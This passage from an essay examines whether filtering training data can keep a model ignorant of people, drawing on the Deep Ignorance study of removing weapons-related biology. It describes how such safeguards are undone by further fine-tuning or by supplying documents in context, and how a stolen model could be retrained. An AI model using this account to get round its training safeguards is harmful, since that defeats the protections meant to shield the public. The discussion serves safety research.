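Deleting every document about people is the simplest way to try to train a model without knowledge of them, but it would leave evidence about people in the remaining text. A physics textbook, for example, is also evidence about its author, who explains the steps that students find hard and skips the easy ones. Fornasiere and colleagues warn that a predictor trained directly on text learns how people pursue their goals through language, as well as facts about the world.

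Contextualisation attaches a source to every claim so that Scientist AI can give more weight to claims from reliable sources. This makes each text's author more prominent, so even false text about astronomy is useful data about people.

Even a question about chemistry can require knowledge of how authors behave. Suppose the probability that a substance melts below 80 °C is 0.5, and a paper is nine times as likely to report that it does if this is true as if it is false. One such paper raises the probability to 0.90. A second paper raises it to about 0.99 if its authors repeated the measurement, but not at all if they copied the figure from the first. Calculating how much the second paper should change the model's estimate therefore requires knowledge of when scientists copy figures instead of measuring for themselves.

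LawZero could avoid modelling authors by training only on direct measurements, executed code and proven statements, which its factual syntax covers. But Bengio and colleagues expect most data outside mathematics and formal science to consist of communication acts. They also rely on the broad pattern of contextualised evidence to determine what factual statements mean. Without that evidence, a model trained on excellent sensor readings might still be unable to interpret a user's statement that "this medicine is safe". Users would probably have to ask questions in formal notation, such as a protein sequence or a theorem written for a proof checker.

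### Removing one subject from the data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data can keep a language model ignorant of a single subject, biology related to weapons. They measured the model's knowledge with questions about relevant but harmless facts, such as what makes an agent effective for bioterrorism.

The filter first flagged any training document that contained at least two key terms from a list, which an existing language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. A small classifier could then read the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training set. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training set. In a later training stage, using the classifier reduced the share of documents removed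 from 9.36 to 4.96 per cent. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They then had to test the models' knowledge rather than their test-taking skill. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on the standard questions, where guessing should score 25, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also wrote a version in which the model never saw the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

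The ignorance was also hard to undo. Other safeguards for models that anyone can download typically fail within a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on the missing subject for 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens, and the filtering still hindered learning. Further training on Wikipedia articles quickly broke the rival safeguard they tested but had no effect on the filtered models.

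Filtering did not stop a model from using information that a user supplied. The team wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and the filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. Adding the rival safeguard, which scrambles a network's processing of the forbidden subject, stopped the models from using the abstracts this way. But no combination of defences held when a model was both trained further and given the abstracts.

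Teaching the models falsehoods worked less well than leaving the subject out. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote the biology documents to include errors and added them to the training data, expecting the models to become even less capable, but the models' scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### From weapons biology to human behaviour

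These results apply to a narrow subject that few documents discuss. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data, but poorly for general tendencies that a model can pick up almost anywhere in that data. They cite two studies in which researchers filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones.

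Some knowledge of human behaviour is precise and appears in few places, such as the result of a particular persuasion experiment. Other knowledge, such as the fact that people dislike losing money, appears in novels, news reports, insurance contracts and complaints about parking fines. Suppose 60 per cent of a 500-billion-token training set reveals something about how people behave, and a filter removes 99 per cent of that text. The remaining 1 per cent is 3 billion tokens, about ten times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to restore the missing biology. Their experiment doesn't show whether a model would stay ignorant after that much exposure. It also doesn't show how capable a model would be after losing more than half of its training text, since their strictest filter removed less than a tenth.

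A thief would also find this filtering easier to reverse than the filtering of dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting good data may be the main obstacle to restoring a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, and they note that the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Someone who stole a model without knowledge of people could retrain it on novels and forum posts, which cost almost nothing.

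Even a model trained on perfectly filtered data could predict some of what people do. The chess engine Stockfish often picks the same move as a human player, although it is not designed to imitate anyone. Similarly, a model of floods could predict that a dam's gates would open when the water was high enough to destroy the dam, even with no training data about operators. It would be worse at predicting habits, fears and mistakes, which are what a fraudster most needs to know about his victims.

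Filtering looks more promising when the target is smaller. A developer could remove profiles of named people, leaked emails and research on how to persuade particular groups. Much of this material is precise and comes from a limited number of documents. Removing it would support a rule against predictions about identifiable people, since a model given a short description of a politician could no longer draw on everything on the internet about her. A user could still paste in her speeches, just as O'Brien's team supplied the abstracts, but the interface could limit that.

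O'Brien and colleagues suggest a use for this weakness. A company could leave sensitive knowledge out of a model and keep it in a separate database, which the model could access only when serving trusted users. LawZero could do the same with records about individuals, giving access to overseers but not to the public. This would be harder to get around than a filter on questions, because the public version would not contain the records.

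### What questions without people are worth

A model confined to science and mathematics could still be very valuable. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, which helps biologists understand diseases and look for drugs. It learned from shapes measured in laboratories and from databases of sequences, not from prose, so it does important science with almost no knowledge of people. Hubinger expects that solving problems of this kind could bring greater economic gains than any other form of advanced AI.

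The mathematical results of 2026 are further evidence of the value of such questions. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples (single cases that disprove a general claim) made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Djbinder therefore found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

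None of these problems is about what an agent will do, so the agent rule would allow them all. But the models that solved them had learned from human text, including centuries of mathematics. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is well defined in four dimensions. This settles half of a prize problem; the other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, the outside experts who accepted the proof, wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that it rests on earlier human work which had not received proper credit. The results show that the questions are valuable, but not that a model trained without knowledge of people could have answered them.

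Such a model might learn some mathematics much as AlphaZero learned chess. It could propose statements, try to prove them, and use a proof checker to test each attempt. The checker's feedback would contain almost nothing about human psychology, but it would not show which of the endless provable statements are interesting. Djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them, which requires information about mathematicians that the model would lack, so users would have to choose the problems themselves.

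A world model that knows about people can answer the same questions through a restricted interface, so a developer can offer this value without removing information about people from the training data. Removing it makes most sense for specialised tools like AlphaFold, which lose little without it. Even the opponent in the 2021 debate wanted to steer AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. A general world model would lose most of its training text, its ability to understand ordinary questions, and the guardrail that is supposed to withhold dangerous answers.
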